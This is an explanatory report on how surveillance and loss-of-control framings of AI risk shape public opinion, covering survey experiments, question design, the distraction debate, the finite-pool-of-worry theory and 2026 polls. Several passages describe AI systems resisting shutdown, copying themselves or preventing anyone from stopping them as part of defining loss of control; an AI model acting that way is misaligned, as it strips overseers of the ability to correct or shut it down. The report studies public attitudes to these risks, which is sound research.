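# How Surveillance and Loss-of-Control Framings Affect Public Attitudes to AI Risk

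## What are the two framings, and how do researchers measure their effects?

Public worry about artificial intelligence (AI) depends partly on which of its dangers people hear about. The surveillance framing concerns governments and companies that use AI to watch people, while the loss-of-control framing concerns AI systems that escape the control of the people who built them. Researchers use polls and experiments to measure how these framings change which harms people fear, how they rank them and which laws they want. Much of the debate is about whether hearing about one danger reduces concern about the other. Someone who reads about AI escaping human control may stop caring about cameras in the street, or may become warier of AI in general.

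Framing means presenting an issue so that one aspect of it stands out, such as who causes a harm or who suffers it. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 1993 definition by the communication scholar Robert Entman, in which a frame can promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. A warning about AI usually comes with a demand for some remedy, and people can accept the warning but reject the remedy.

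### Surveillance, discrimination and loss of control

This report mainly compares surveillance and loss-of-control framings. It also includes discrimination because experimenters often use biased systems to represent the present harms of AI in general.

| Framing | Who acts | Who suffers | When | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | States or companies, using AI as a tool | The people they monitor | Now | Limits on what the watchers may collect and use |
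| Discrimination | AI systems that treat groups unequally, usually without anyone intending it | Members of the disfavoured groups | Now | Bias tests and a right to contest decisions |
| Loss of control | AI systems acting against human intentions and resisting correction | Potentially everyone | Mostly later | Safety tests before release, incident reports, a working off switch |

A short message for each might run as follows. The wording is an illustration and comes from no study.

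- Surveillance: "Police forces and employers are using AI to track your face, your messages and your movements. The law should limit what they can collect."
- Discrimination: "AI systems that screen job applications turn away qualified people because of their race or sex. Companies should have to test for bias."
- Loss of control: "AI systems increasingly act on their own, and their makers may not be able to stop them. No company should release a system it cannot shut down."

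The surveillance message describes harm from an AI that works as its owner wants, while the loss-of-control message describes harm from an AI that does not. Experts make a similar distinction. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,725 risks from 74 expert taxonomies and coded each one by who or what causes it and whether it is intentional, meaning an expected result of pursuing a goal. In the category that contains surveillance, experts attributed 72% of the risks to humans and described 89% as intentional. For unfair discrimination, they attributed 71% to the AI system and described 78% as unintentional. For AI that pursues its own goals against human ones, they attributed 74% to the system and described 52% as intentional.

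These figures describe how experts sort risks, and newspapers or campaigners may present them differently. The 72% is for a category that includes disinformation and propaganda as well as surveillance. Still, the pattern explains why discrimination is hard to group with either surveillance or loss of control. Like surveillance, it already happens, and like loss of control, it involves a system doing something nobody asked for.

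Loss of control is the hardest of the three to define. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as advanced AI coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", and includes cases in which people passively hand over control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which does not require the loss to be permanent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions and found no agreement. They proposed a scale from deviations that people can contain fairly easily, through great but containable damage, to human extinction. A loss-of-control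 message as the table describes it covers only some of these cases, because the system has to act against human intentions. It excludes a society that drifts into letting AI decide everything.

The "when" column is also less settled than it looks. The Singapore document cites recent tests of whether AI systems resist shutdown or copy themselves, and describes highly autonomous systems as an imminent concern. The remedies have also begun to become law. Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers must identify and report, and that the European code requires companies to assess and reduce the risk.

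Many experiments use existential risk in place of loss of control. An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and either can occur without the other. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) points out that people could lose control of an AI system without catastrophe. People could also use a perfectly obedient system to build a weapon that kills millions. The same report notes that the well-known statement on extinction risk from AI, which several hundred researchers signed, does not explicitly mention loss of control. An experiment that uses extinction headlines is therefore evidence about loss of control only to the extent that the headlines describe AI systems escaping human control.

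### How a survey experiment works

Researchers can test whether a message changes opinion with a survey experiment, which randomly assigns people to read different texts. With enough participants, the groups start out alike in age, politics and prior opinion, apart from chance differences. If their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the texts caused the difference. An ordinary poll can show that people who fear surveillance also tend to fear rogue AI, but not that a message about one changed their view of the other, because people who already distrust technology may both seek out alarming stories and give alarmed answers.

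Bingaman and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind on AI. They surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, when the AI most people would have recognised was Siri and Alexa. Everyone read the same short definition of AI, and the control group read nothing more. A second group also read that some people say AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems" (the "social progress" sentence). A third group instead read that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" sentence). The rest read both sentences in random order.

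The researchers also randomly varied the pictures, showing participants no picture, the virtual assistants, two friendly-looking robots, or film villains such as the Terminator. With four texts and four picture conditions, there were sixteen combinations. Participants then stated how much they supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 4, reversed the scores for the ban, and averaged the three.

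Average support was 2.59 among people who read the progress sentence, 2.41 among those who read the Pandora's box sentence, 2.55 among those who read both, and 2.50 in the control group. The gap between the progress and Pandora's box groups was larger than chance would readily explain, but small. The researchers calculated it as about a sixth of a standard deviation, a common measure of how widely answers spread. Neither group differed reliably from the control group. Pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but they mattered in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the progress sentence with Siri and Alexa, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the Pandora's box sentence with the film villains.

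Bingaman and colleagues acknowledge that a single sentence on a screen is a weak treatment, and they measured opinion immediately afterwards. The bigger limitation for comparing surveillance with loss of control is that the experiment compared a message about a danger with one about a benefit. The Pandora's box sentence does not mention surveillance or make clear whether people or machines cause the trouble, and the questions measured support for AI as a whole. The experiment therefore cannot show whether fear of one harm displaces fear of another.

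A control group helps researchers identify which framing changed people's attitudes. Suppose one group reads about surveillance and another about rogue AI, and the rogue-AI readers end up less worried about surveillance. The rogue-AI article may have distracted them from surveillance, or the surveillance article may have raised worry among its own readers while the rogue-AI readers' worry stayed the same. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only by comparing both groups with one that reads neither article.

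The choice of question matters as well. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law et al., 2025) reviewed the field using a database of about 1,800 survey questions and found that the vast majority measure what people think about AI, while far fewer measure what people feel or do. A shorter account of the same work, *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare et al., 2025), warns that simple differences in terminology can produce vastly different answers. Two experiments may therefore seem to disagree only because their questions were worded differently.

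### Rating questions and forced-choice questions

For studying whether concerns about different harms compete, the most important difference in wording is between rating and forced-choice questions. In a rating question, people score each harm separately, for instance from 0 to 10, so all the scores can rise together. In a forced-choice question, people pick the worst harm or rank several, so one harm can gain only if another loses.

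The invented figures below show how much the two can differ. In this example, one group reads nothing and another reads an article about AI systems that resist shutdown. Both groups then rate three harms from 0 to 10, and the average ratings determine the ranks.

| Harm | Rating, no article | Rating, after article | Rank, no article | Rank, after article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 7.0 | 7.2 | 1 | 2 |
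| Loss of control | 6.4 | 7.6 | 2 | 1 |
| Discrimination | 5.8 | 5.9 | 3 | 3 |

Every rating is higher among those who read the article, but surveillance no longer ranks first. A researcher who looked only at the ratings could report a spillover, in which a warning about rogue AI makes people slightly more worried about surveillance, while one who looked only at the same people's rankings might report that rogue AI had displaced surveillance.

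Neither kind of question is simply better. Ratings let people avoid hard choices. In *A Test of the Form-Resistant Correlation Hypothesis*, Krosnick and Alwin examined 466 American adults' answers about the qualities they valued in children, and found evidence that some respondents rate everything as highly and equally desirable. Respondents who did the same with dangers would score surveillance, discrimination and loss of control all at, say, 9, which would hide any priorities they had. High scores also produce a ceiling effect. If nearly everyone already rates a harm at the top of the scale, its average score has little room to rise, so a real spillover may not appear in the data.

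Forced-choice questions have the opposite fault, because they can make concern about a risk appear to fall when it hasn't. If an article persuades some readers to name loss of control as their greatest worry, the share naming other risks falls, even if none of those readers has become less worried about them.

### Three things that "compete" can mean

The claim that one fear about AI competes with another can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

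In the strict sense, crowding out means that a rise in one concern causes a fall in another. For example, reading about rogue AI would make people less worried about surveillance than they would otherwise have been. The distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk lowers concern about present harms, predicts this effect for individuals. Researchers can detect this effect with ratings of concern if the study has a control group.

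It can mean that surveillance drops in rank from first place to second, as in the invented table, while worry about it holds steady or grows. This is a weaker result than a fall in concern, but it still matters because legislators have limited time, and a voter who fears both dangers may want them to deal with one first.

It can also mean that support falls for regulation aimed at a harm. After reading about rogue AI, someone might remain just as worried about surveillance but stop supporting a law that restricts government monitoring, because the government now seems to need wide powers to catch dangerous systems. Worry could also fade while support for the law stays the same. Researchers can detect a change in support only by asking about that particular law, since people who say yes to "regulating AI" may have quite different laws in mind.

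Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used an unusually thorough set of measures across their experiments, including ratings, rankings and questions on AI policy. Even this design measures only the views of individual respondents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, points out that the dangers may still compete for funding, expertise and regulators' attention even if individuals' concern doesn't change. For example, a ministry can shift its budget from privacy to rogue AI while public opinion stays the same.

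### What most experiments actually compare

Few experiments directly compare surveillance and loss-of-control framings. Researchers usually compare "existential" with "immediate" risks, and often leave surveillance out of the immediate category. Hoes and Gilardi describe the existential story as one in which AI systems could elude human control, which is close to loss of control, but their examples of immediate harm are bias, misinformation, deepfakes and job losses. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and contrasted extinction with "proximate harms", which it lists as lost jobs, unstable relationships and poor mental health. Findings about harms like these may also apply to surveillance, but that would need testing, because losing a job to a machine doesn't involve being watched, and limits on data collection would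 do little to remedy it.

Questions about privacy come closer to measuring concern about surveillance, but they are not a safe substitute for questions about surveillance itself. Slattery and colleagues note that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking sensitive information from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. These problems have different causes and remedies. Expert taxonomies most often attribute privacy breaches that involve leaking or inferring information to the AI system, and more often classify the harm as accidental than deliberate.

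"Human misuse of AI" is too broad a label for the surveillance framing. It covers harm that people do with AI that remains under their control, but surveillance is only a part of that. Slattery and colleagues divide misuse into three groups. One combines surveillance with disinformation and censorship, another covers cyberattacks and weapons, and the third covers fraud and scams. A respondent who names misuse as the greatest danger of AI may be thinking of an engineered virus, or of a phone call in a cloned voice asking for money.

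## Why might one fear about AI crowd out another?

The claim that fear of rogue AI distracts people from present harms is older than ChatGPT. In *There is a blind spot in AI research*, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo (2016) argued that fears about the future of AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Public debate had dwelt on thought experiments, above all on a machine that rules or destroys humanity. They also complained that the field had no agreed method for assessing the effects of existing systems on people over time. One of their examples was a set of "heat maps" that an algorithm generated in Chicago to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. According to a study they cite, the maps made the police more likely to target certain people and did not reduce crime.

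Crawford and Calo wrote about what researchers study and what funders pay for. They did not claim that reading about superintelligence makes a person less worried about the police. The argument broadened in 2023, after AI executives joined researchers in signing the statement on extinction risk. That June, an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price (2024) quotes and criticises the editorial in *Big bang, low bar*.

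The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily M. Bender made a similar case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023). They open with wrongful arrests, "an expanding surveillance dragnet", defamation and deepfake pornography, and call these the real threat of AI. Few versions of the argument set surveillance directly against extinction in this way. *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* (2023), by four AI researchers including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, is another that does. It puts mass surveillance first in its list of dangers that regulators and the public might neglect, and it explains in the most detail how that neglect would happen.

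### Attention, resources and company interests

The distraction hypothesis usually combines three claims, about attention, money and motives, and any of them could be true without the others.

Richards and colleagues argue that people and institutions have limited attention, and that people take cues from each other about what deserves it. Public debate then tends to settle on one topic. If that topic is rogue AI, people hear less about face recognition and may come to care less about it.

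The claim about resources concerns institutions. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study a limited number of problems, and funders have to choose what to fund. Richards and colleagues add that a rule written for one danger can make another harder to address. For example, limits on the public release of AI models might help prevent an AI system from spreading beyond human control, but they could also make AI systems less transparent and monopolies harder to prevent.

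The *Nature* editorial held that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating them. Hanna and Bender point to what they call toothless voluntary commitments that AI executives made to President Biden in the summer of 2023. But a company could profit from talk of extinction without anyone becoming less worried about surveillance. Industry leaders also disagreed about how much attention extinction deserved. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, warned in November 2023 against letting speculative predictions crowd out more immediate problems. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, had said that summer that it was absurd to devote all of the public's attention to whether a superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity.

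### The replies

Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, answers the *Nature* editorial with a rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price's crude benchmark is commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per ten million flights. Price thinks a technology that might kill everyone should be safer than that. Since leading AI scientists think the danger is real, Price argues, anyone who wants to set it aside needs a very strong case, and the editors of *Nature* lacked the expertise to make one.

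This argument concerns how much attention the danger deserves, so it would hold even if attention to rogue AI did reduce attention to surveillance. Price also says that people can care about both. Good regulation has to deal with both, and decisions about AI today may limit the choices available later.

Richards and colleagues had anticipated the appeal to high stakes and compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If the stakes are high enough, such reasoning can justify prioritizing almost anything. They note that an asteroid could also end humanity, yet governments spend relatively little on preventing a strike because one is unlikely and other problems are more pressing. Price responds to this kind of objection by arguing that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

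Much of the disagreement about distraction is therefore about probability. Someone who thinks loss of control is extremely unlikely will regard attention to it as wasted, even if it takes none away from surveillance, while someone who thinks it fairly likely may find some loss of attention to surveillance acceptable. Evidence about public opinion can't settle how likely loss of control is, but it can show whether attention to that risk reduces attention to surveillance.

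Other critics of the hypothesis argue that one fear about AI does not crowd out another, because the two strengthen each other. For example, a person who learns that a company cannot control its chatbot has a new reason to doubt what the company says about its cameras. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) makes the related argument that taking the extreme dangers seriously is no reason to stop talking about present harms.

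The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic, wrote *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) with Seth Lazar and Jeremy Howard. They argued that if the people who signed the extinction statement really thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. Narayanan has since changed his mind about the distraction argument, saying publicly in 2025 that it had been wrong about both individuals' opinions and the groups that lobby for AI policy. He said that the groups concerned with safety and those concerned with ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, despite being generally unwilling to work together.

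The argument that fears about AI complement each other is weaker for surveillance than for discrimination. A test before release might catch both a biased system and a dangerous one. But a face-recognition system that works exactly as the police want would pass such a test, so people who oppose it need a different law.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions the division in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), which contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one. In the second, harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken a society's institutions until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. On this view, work against surveillance may also reduce existential risk. However, a society could collapse this way without any AI system resisting its makers, so the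 argument connects surveillance more firmly to existential risk than to loss of control.

### Did present harms lose attention after the spring of 2023?

Existential risk suddenly became a mainstream topic in the spring of 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in early May to warn about the technology, and the extinction statement followed on 30 May. If the distraction hypothesis is right, attention to present harms should have fallen in the months that followed. At the end of the year, an AI governance worker who admits to being closer to the existential-risk side looked for signs of this in government policy, Google searches, Twitter followers and charitable grants, and in a comparison with environmentalism.

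There were few signs that concern about existential risk had distracted people from AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Advocates who work on present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. The best evidence for distraction was the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle the other harms.

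The more detailed search data covered four issues and ten advocates and organisations. Searches for eleven of the fourteen were higher after the surge of interest in existential risk than in the months before it. This proves little, because ChatGPT had increased interest in everything to do with AI. The writer therefore fitted a statistical model that controlled for general interest in AI and estimated how much searches for existential risk increased or reduced these other searches.

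| Search topic | Estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in searches for existential risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emily M. Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

The effects are also measured in standard deviations. For ten of the fourteen search topics, including algorithmic bias, the interval contains zero, so the data are consistent with either a small gain or a small loss. Of the other four effects, two are positive and two are negative. Surveillance was not one of the topics, so the results are only indirect evidence about it.

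Data of this kind cannot settle the matter because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without the extinction statement. Grants to groups working on present harms might have grown even faster. In place of that comparison, the model relies on the assumption that only general interest in AI drives searches for both existential risk and the other topics, which is hard to believe. When Hinton resigned, for instance, journalists may have called Bender for a rebuttal, and searches for both would have risen without anyone becoming more concerned about bias. The writer calls the evidence weak for this reason.

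Searches and follower counts also measure attention, and people can stop looking something up while remaining just as worried about it. Polls taken before and after the big AI stories of 2026 measure worry, but they have no comparison group of people who weren't exposed to the stories. Hoes and Gilardi avoided this problem by randomly assigning headlines to people.

### Is worry a fixed quantity?

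The claim about attention draws on an older idea from psychology called the "finite pool of worry". According to this theory, people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they become more worried about one threat, they become less worried about others. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls.

Some early support came from a study of farmers on the Argentine Pampas. Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004), in *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making*, showed farmers a seasonal climate forecast during a crop-planning exercise. Afterwards the farmers saw the climate as a greater risk and were less concerned about political uncertainty, which the researchers said suggests a finite pool of worry. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*,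 argued that because worry moves people to protect themselves, campaigners need to raise concern about global warming carefully, or they may lower concern about other risks that matter. The distraction hypothesis is very nearly the same argument applied to rogue AI.

An experiment in *Affect and the Perception of Risk* (Tversky and Johnson, 1981) suggests the opposite. Participants read a graphic, newspaper-style account of one person's death, supposedly as part of a study of reporting. Then, in what looked like an unrelated questionnaire, they estimated how many people die of various causes. The story contained almost no information about how common any cause of death was, so in principle it should not have affected their estimates. Tversky and Johnson thought that a story about leukaemia might raise estimates for leukaemia alone, for similar diseases such as lung cancer as well, or for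 every cause of death.

In a study by Tversky and Johnson, reading a story about a death raised people's estimates of every risk, including tornadoes and plane crashes as well as cancers. Readers' estimates were about 40% higher than those of people who had read no story. In a further study, the effect extended to divorce and bankruptcy, and a depressing story that involved no death or danger had almost as large an effect as the others. Tversky and Johnson concluded that the stories had worked by putting readers in a bad mood. In a fuller paper two years later, they reported that a cheerful story lowered people's estimates of all the risks.

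The two theories make opposite predictions about a warning, but their early evidence is hard to compare because the farmers reported how concerned they were, while Tversky and Johnson's participants estimated how often things happen. A person can decide that plane crashes are more common than they thought without becoming more worried about them.

### Climate worry during the pandemic

COVID-19, a frightening new threat that arrived within weeks, let researchers test on a much larger scale whether people worry less about climate change when they start worrying about something else.

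*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys of the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, about three months into lockdown. On three of four questions about how serious climate change is, the average answer did not change detectably. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Attention fell much further, with the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" dropping from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the six months from March 2020.

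Weber helped run another test of her theory. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tracked attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. A poster on the same project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), reports about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As attention to COVID-19 grew, people paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. People who became more worried about the virus tended to become more worried about climate change too, and those who saw the two threats as related accounted for only part of this pattern. The researchers concluded that the pool of attention may be finite, but that there is little evidence of a finite pool of worry.

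Other studies confirm the fall in attention. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) counted every link that Americans shared on Facebook and found that sharing of climate content fell by 80% as COVID-19 spread in the spring of 2020.

Some evidence does suggest that one worry can crowd out another. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) reports that tweets about climate change expressed less fear and anxiety when COVID-19 surged, even after controlling for news coverage and natural disasters. The effect weakened in 2021 and again in 2022. However, these tweets came only from people who were still posting about the climate, and the anxious ones may have been posting about the virus instead. Earlier research, which Evensen and colleagues cite, found that the 2008 recession displaced concern about the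 climate. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed.

On balance, evidence from the pandemic counts against the strong form of the theory. If months of lockdown barely reduced concern about the climate, a few headlines about rogue AI seem unlikely to reduce concern about surveillance much. But many people have thought much less about AI than about climate change, so their opinions may be easier to shift. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry, and that opinions become more fixed as a subject becomes familiar. Climate protests and Australian wildfires during the British survey period could also have hidden some of the pandemic's effect.

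### What each theory predicts

None of the psychologists had AI in mind, but their theories imply different results for an experiment in which some people read about loss of control, others read nothing, and everyone then answers questions about surveillance. The table compares the first group with the second.

| If this is right | Rating of surveillance | Rank of surveillance among AI harms | Support for limits on surveillance |
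|---|---|---|---|
| Worry is finite | Falls | Falls | Falls, since worry drives the wish to act |
| Attention is finite, worry is not | Stays the same | Falls | Stays the same for a law considered alone, falls when people choose which law should come first |
| Worry spreads from one AI harm to others | Rises | Falls if worry about loss of control rises more | Rises |
| An upsetting text makes everything look worse | Rises, as do ratings of dangers unrelated to AI | Stays about the same | Rises slightly, if at all |

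A fall in rank is consistent with the theories in the first three rows, so rankings alone are weak evidence about which theory is right. Ratings are more useful, because only the finite pool of worry theory predicts that they will fall. Steady ratings would not rule that theory out, though. Worry about rogue AI might reduce worry about crime or the cost of living instead of worry about surveillance, and a questionnaire that covered only AI would miss this.

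A question about an unrelated danger, such as plane crashes, would help with this and also distinguish between the last two rows. If readers of a warning about rogue AI also become more worried about plane crashes, the text has probably just upset them. If only their concern about AI harms rises, they are connecting one danger of AI with another. A bad mood also passes quickly, so it would be unlikely to explain a rise in concern about surveillance that lasted a few weeks.

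## Which AI harms do people say worry them most?

When pollsters ask Americans to rate each danger separately, more say they are concerned about surveillance than about technology wiping out humanity. When Americans have to choose, they more often pick harm that people do with AI than harm that AI systems do on their own. However, none of the polls described here had people choose directly between surveillance and loss of control, and their wording varies so much that comparing percentages across polls is often misleading.

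Polls like these show how worried people already are, and therefore how much room is left for a warning to increase that worry. They can't test whether worrying about one harm makes people worry less about another.

### YouGov's survey on technology

YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) covers privacy, surveillance, discrimination and extinction in one questionnaire. YouGov surveyed 2,177 adult US citizens online between 18 February and 1 March 2026. It asked, "How concerned are you about the effects of technology on the following?" Each person answered for 15 effects picked at random from a list of 25. In a separate question, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the possibility of a technology causing "the end of the human race on Earth".

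| Subject | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 63% | 21% | 84% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 29% | 83% |
| Government surveillance | 50% | 26% | 76% |
| Corporate power | 42% | 28% | 70% |
| The job market | 30% | 32% | 62% |
| Discrimination | 26% | 31% | 57% |
| End of the human race | 14% | 26% | 41% |

The last row does not quite add up because of rounding. Surveillance leads extinction by 35 percentage points in total, and the share who are very concerned about surveillance is more than three times as large as the share who are very concerned about extinction.

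These questions are about technology in general, so a respondent who worries about surveillance may have been thinking of phone tracking or ordinary security cameras, and one who worries about the end of the human race may have been thinking of nuclear weapons. Government surveillance already exists, so people mainly have to decide how much it bothers them, whereas with human extinction they also have to judge how likely it is. Someone could think extinction by far the worse outcome and still answer "not very concerned" because it seems remote.

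The high totals for privacy and surveillance could produce a ceiling effect in an experiment. Counting only people who are very concerned would leave more room to detect an increase, since about half of respondents did not give that answer for either subject.

### Polls on AI and privacy

Polls about AI itself also find widespread pessimism about privacy. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 and asked what the increased use of AI would do to their personal information. Seventy-one percent thought it would make the information less secure, 3% thought it would make it more secure, 10% expected little difference and 16% were not sure.

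Fox News polled 1,001 registered voters between 17 and 20 April 2026 and asked whether AI helps or hurts in six areas. People's privacy had the most negative result, with 63% saying AI hurts it, 13% saying AI helps and 23% saying it makes no difference. Job creation came next, with 56% saying AI hurts it and 21% saying AI helps.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found much the same in a survey of 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July. Of those surveyed, 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on "personal privacy and data security" over the next ten years, and 6% expected a positive one. This was the most negative result among the 13 areas in the report, although Annenberg had asked about seven of them several months earlier.

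These polls provide limited evidence about surveillance. None of the three questions mentions a government or an employer watching people, and Pew and Annenberg both asked about security, so respondents may have been thinking of hackers. The polls also measured what people expect AI to do, and a person can expect it to damage privacy without worrying much about it.

### A rating and a forced choice in the same poll

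Concern about human survival looks much higher in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September after warnings about rogue AI agents. In the poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

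Quinnipiac also asked people which of two dangers concerned them more, and 52% chose "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity", while 33% chose "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity". Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that they expected no harm to humanity.

The two results are compatible because respondents rated their concern in the first question and had to choose the greater of two concerns in the second. Someone who would score rogue AI at 7 out of 10 and human misuse at 8 would be counted both in the 73% who were at least somewhat concerned about human survival and in the 52% who worried more about human misuse than about autonomous agents.

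Many respondents must have combined the answers in some way like this. Concern about human survival was reported by 73%, but only 33% chose autonomous agents as the greater worry, so at least 40% were concerned about survival and did not choose agents.

The survival question also doesn't specify how AI would threaten humanity. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could worry about human survival and still name human misuse as the bigger danger, so only some of the concern behind the 73% is about loss of control.

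Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, interpreted the results as showing that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm. But the forced-choice question shows only that more people chose human misuse as their greater worry, and each of them may have been just slightly more worried about it. To measure how much more human misuse worries people, Quinnipiac would have needed to ask them to rate the two dangers separately.

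Other answers in the poll suggest distrust of AI and of the people who make it. Fifty-three percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed since Quinnipiac's previous AI poll in March. Seventy-four percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported independent safety standards for these companies, even if the standards slowed development.

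YouGov's 41% and Quinnipiac's 73% seven months later are answers to different questions, so they aren't good evidence that fear of extinction nearly doubled. YouGov asked about a technology causing the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether AI could potentially threaten human survival, which is easier to agree with. News about rogue agents may also have raised concern, but we can't tell by how much from these two polls.

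CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) includes a question closer to loss of control. Most Americans in that poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This question specifies who causes the harm more clearly than a question about survival does, and it covers harms well short of extinction.

### Sixteen concerns about AI

A smaller study allows a more direct comparison because its participants rated mass surveillance and superintelligent AI on the same scale. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports on a survey of 403 Americans that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. Participants saw 16 possible concerns one at a time, in random order, and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned").

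Misinformation had the highest average rating, followed by scams and then by the concerns closest to surveillance, discrimination and loss of control.

| Rank out of 16 | Concern | Meaning in the study |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Authoritarian control | Regimes or other powerful bodies use AI for mass surveillance, manipulation and repression |
| 5 | Concentration of power | A few people, companies or governments dominate society by monopolising advanced AI |
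| 7 | Ceding control | AI takes over more and more decisions and people have less say |
| 10 | Bias and discrimination | AI treats some groups unfairly because of biased data or flawed design |
| 13 | Superintelligence | AI far surpasses humans and gains the power to shape civilisation, perhaps harmfully |

Authoritarian control is close to the surveillance framing, though it also covers manipulation and repression. Some participants read a longer description of it, which was mostly about monitoring and gave examples such as facial recognition cameras and AI that searches private messages for dissent.

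Loss of control is harder to match to a single harm in the ranking. The longer description of superintelligence fits this framing well, because it explained that an AI with a goal would have a reason to prevent anyone from stopping it. But half the participants saw only a one-sentence definition, which did not mention resistance to humans. Ceding control, which ranked six places higher than superintelligence, involves no resistance. Its examples were algorithms that choose which advertisements to run or which video plays next, decisions that people hand over voluntarily.

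The gap between authoritarian control and superintelligence is hard to explain by chance. The 95% confidence intervals of the top three concerns, which show the margin of error around each average, do not overlap with those of any of the bottom 12. Differences within the middle of the list are less certain, so the study is weak evidence that discrimination worries people more than superintelligence does. Participants may also have been unusually well informed, since 74% said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI.

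Even concerns near the bottom of the list often received high ratings. Every concern averaged above 2, the score for "somewhat concerned", except the last, which was the possible suffering of AI systems. Superintelligence ranked thirteenth, but people still took it fairly seriously.

People who worried about one of the 16 concerns also tended to worry about the others. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If everyone had the same fixed amount of worry to divide among the concerns, the correlations would be slightly negative on average, because more worry about one would mean less about others.

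The correlations rule out only a crude version of the finite pool of worry hypothesis, since some people may have larger pools than others. They also don't show that worry about one harm spills over to others, because a general distrust of technology or a habit of choosing high numbers could raise all of a person's ratings.

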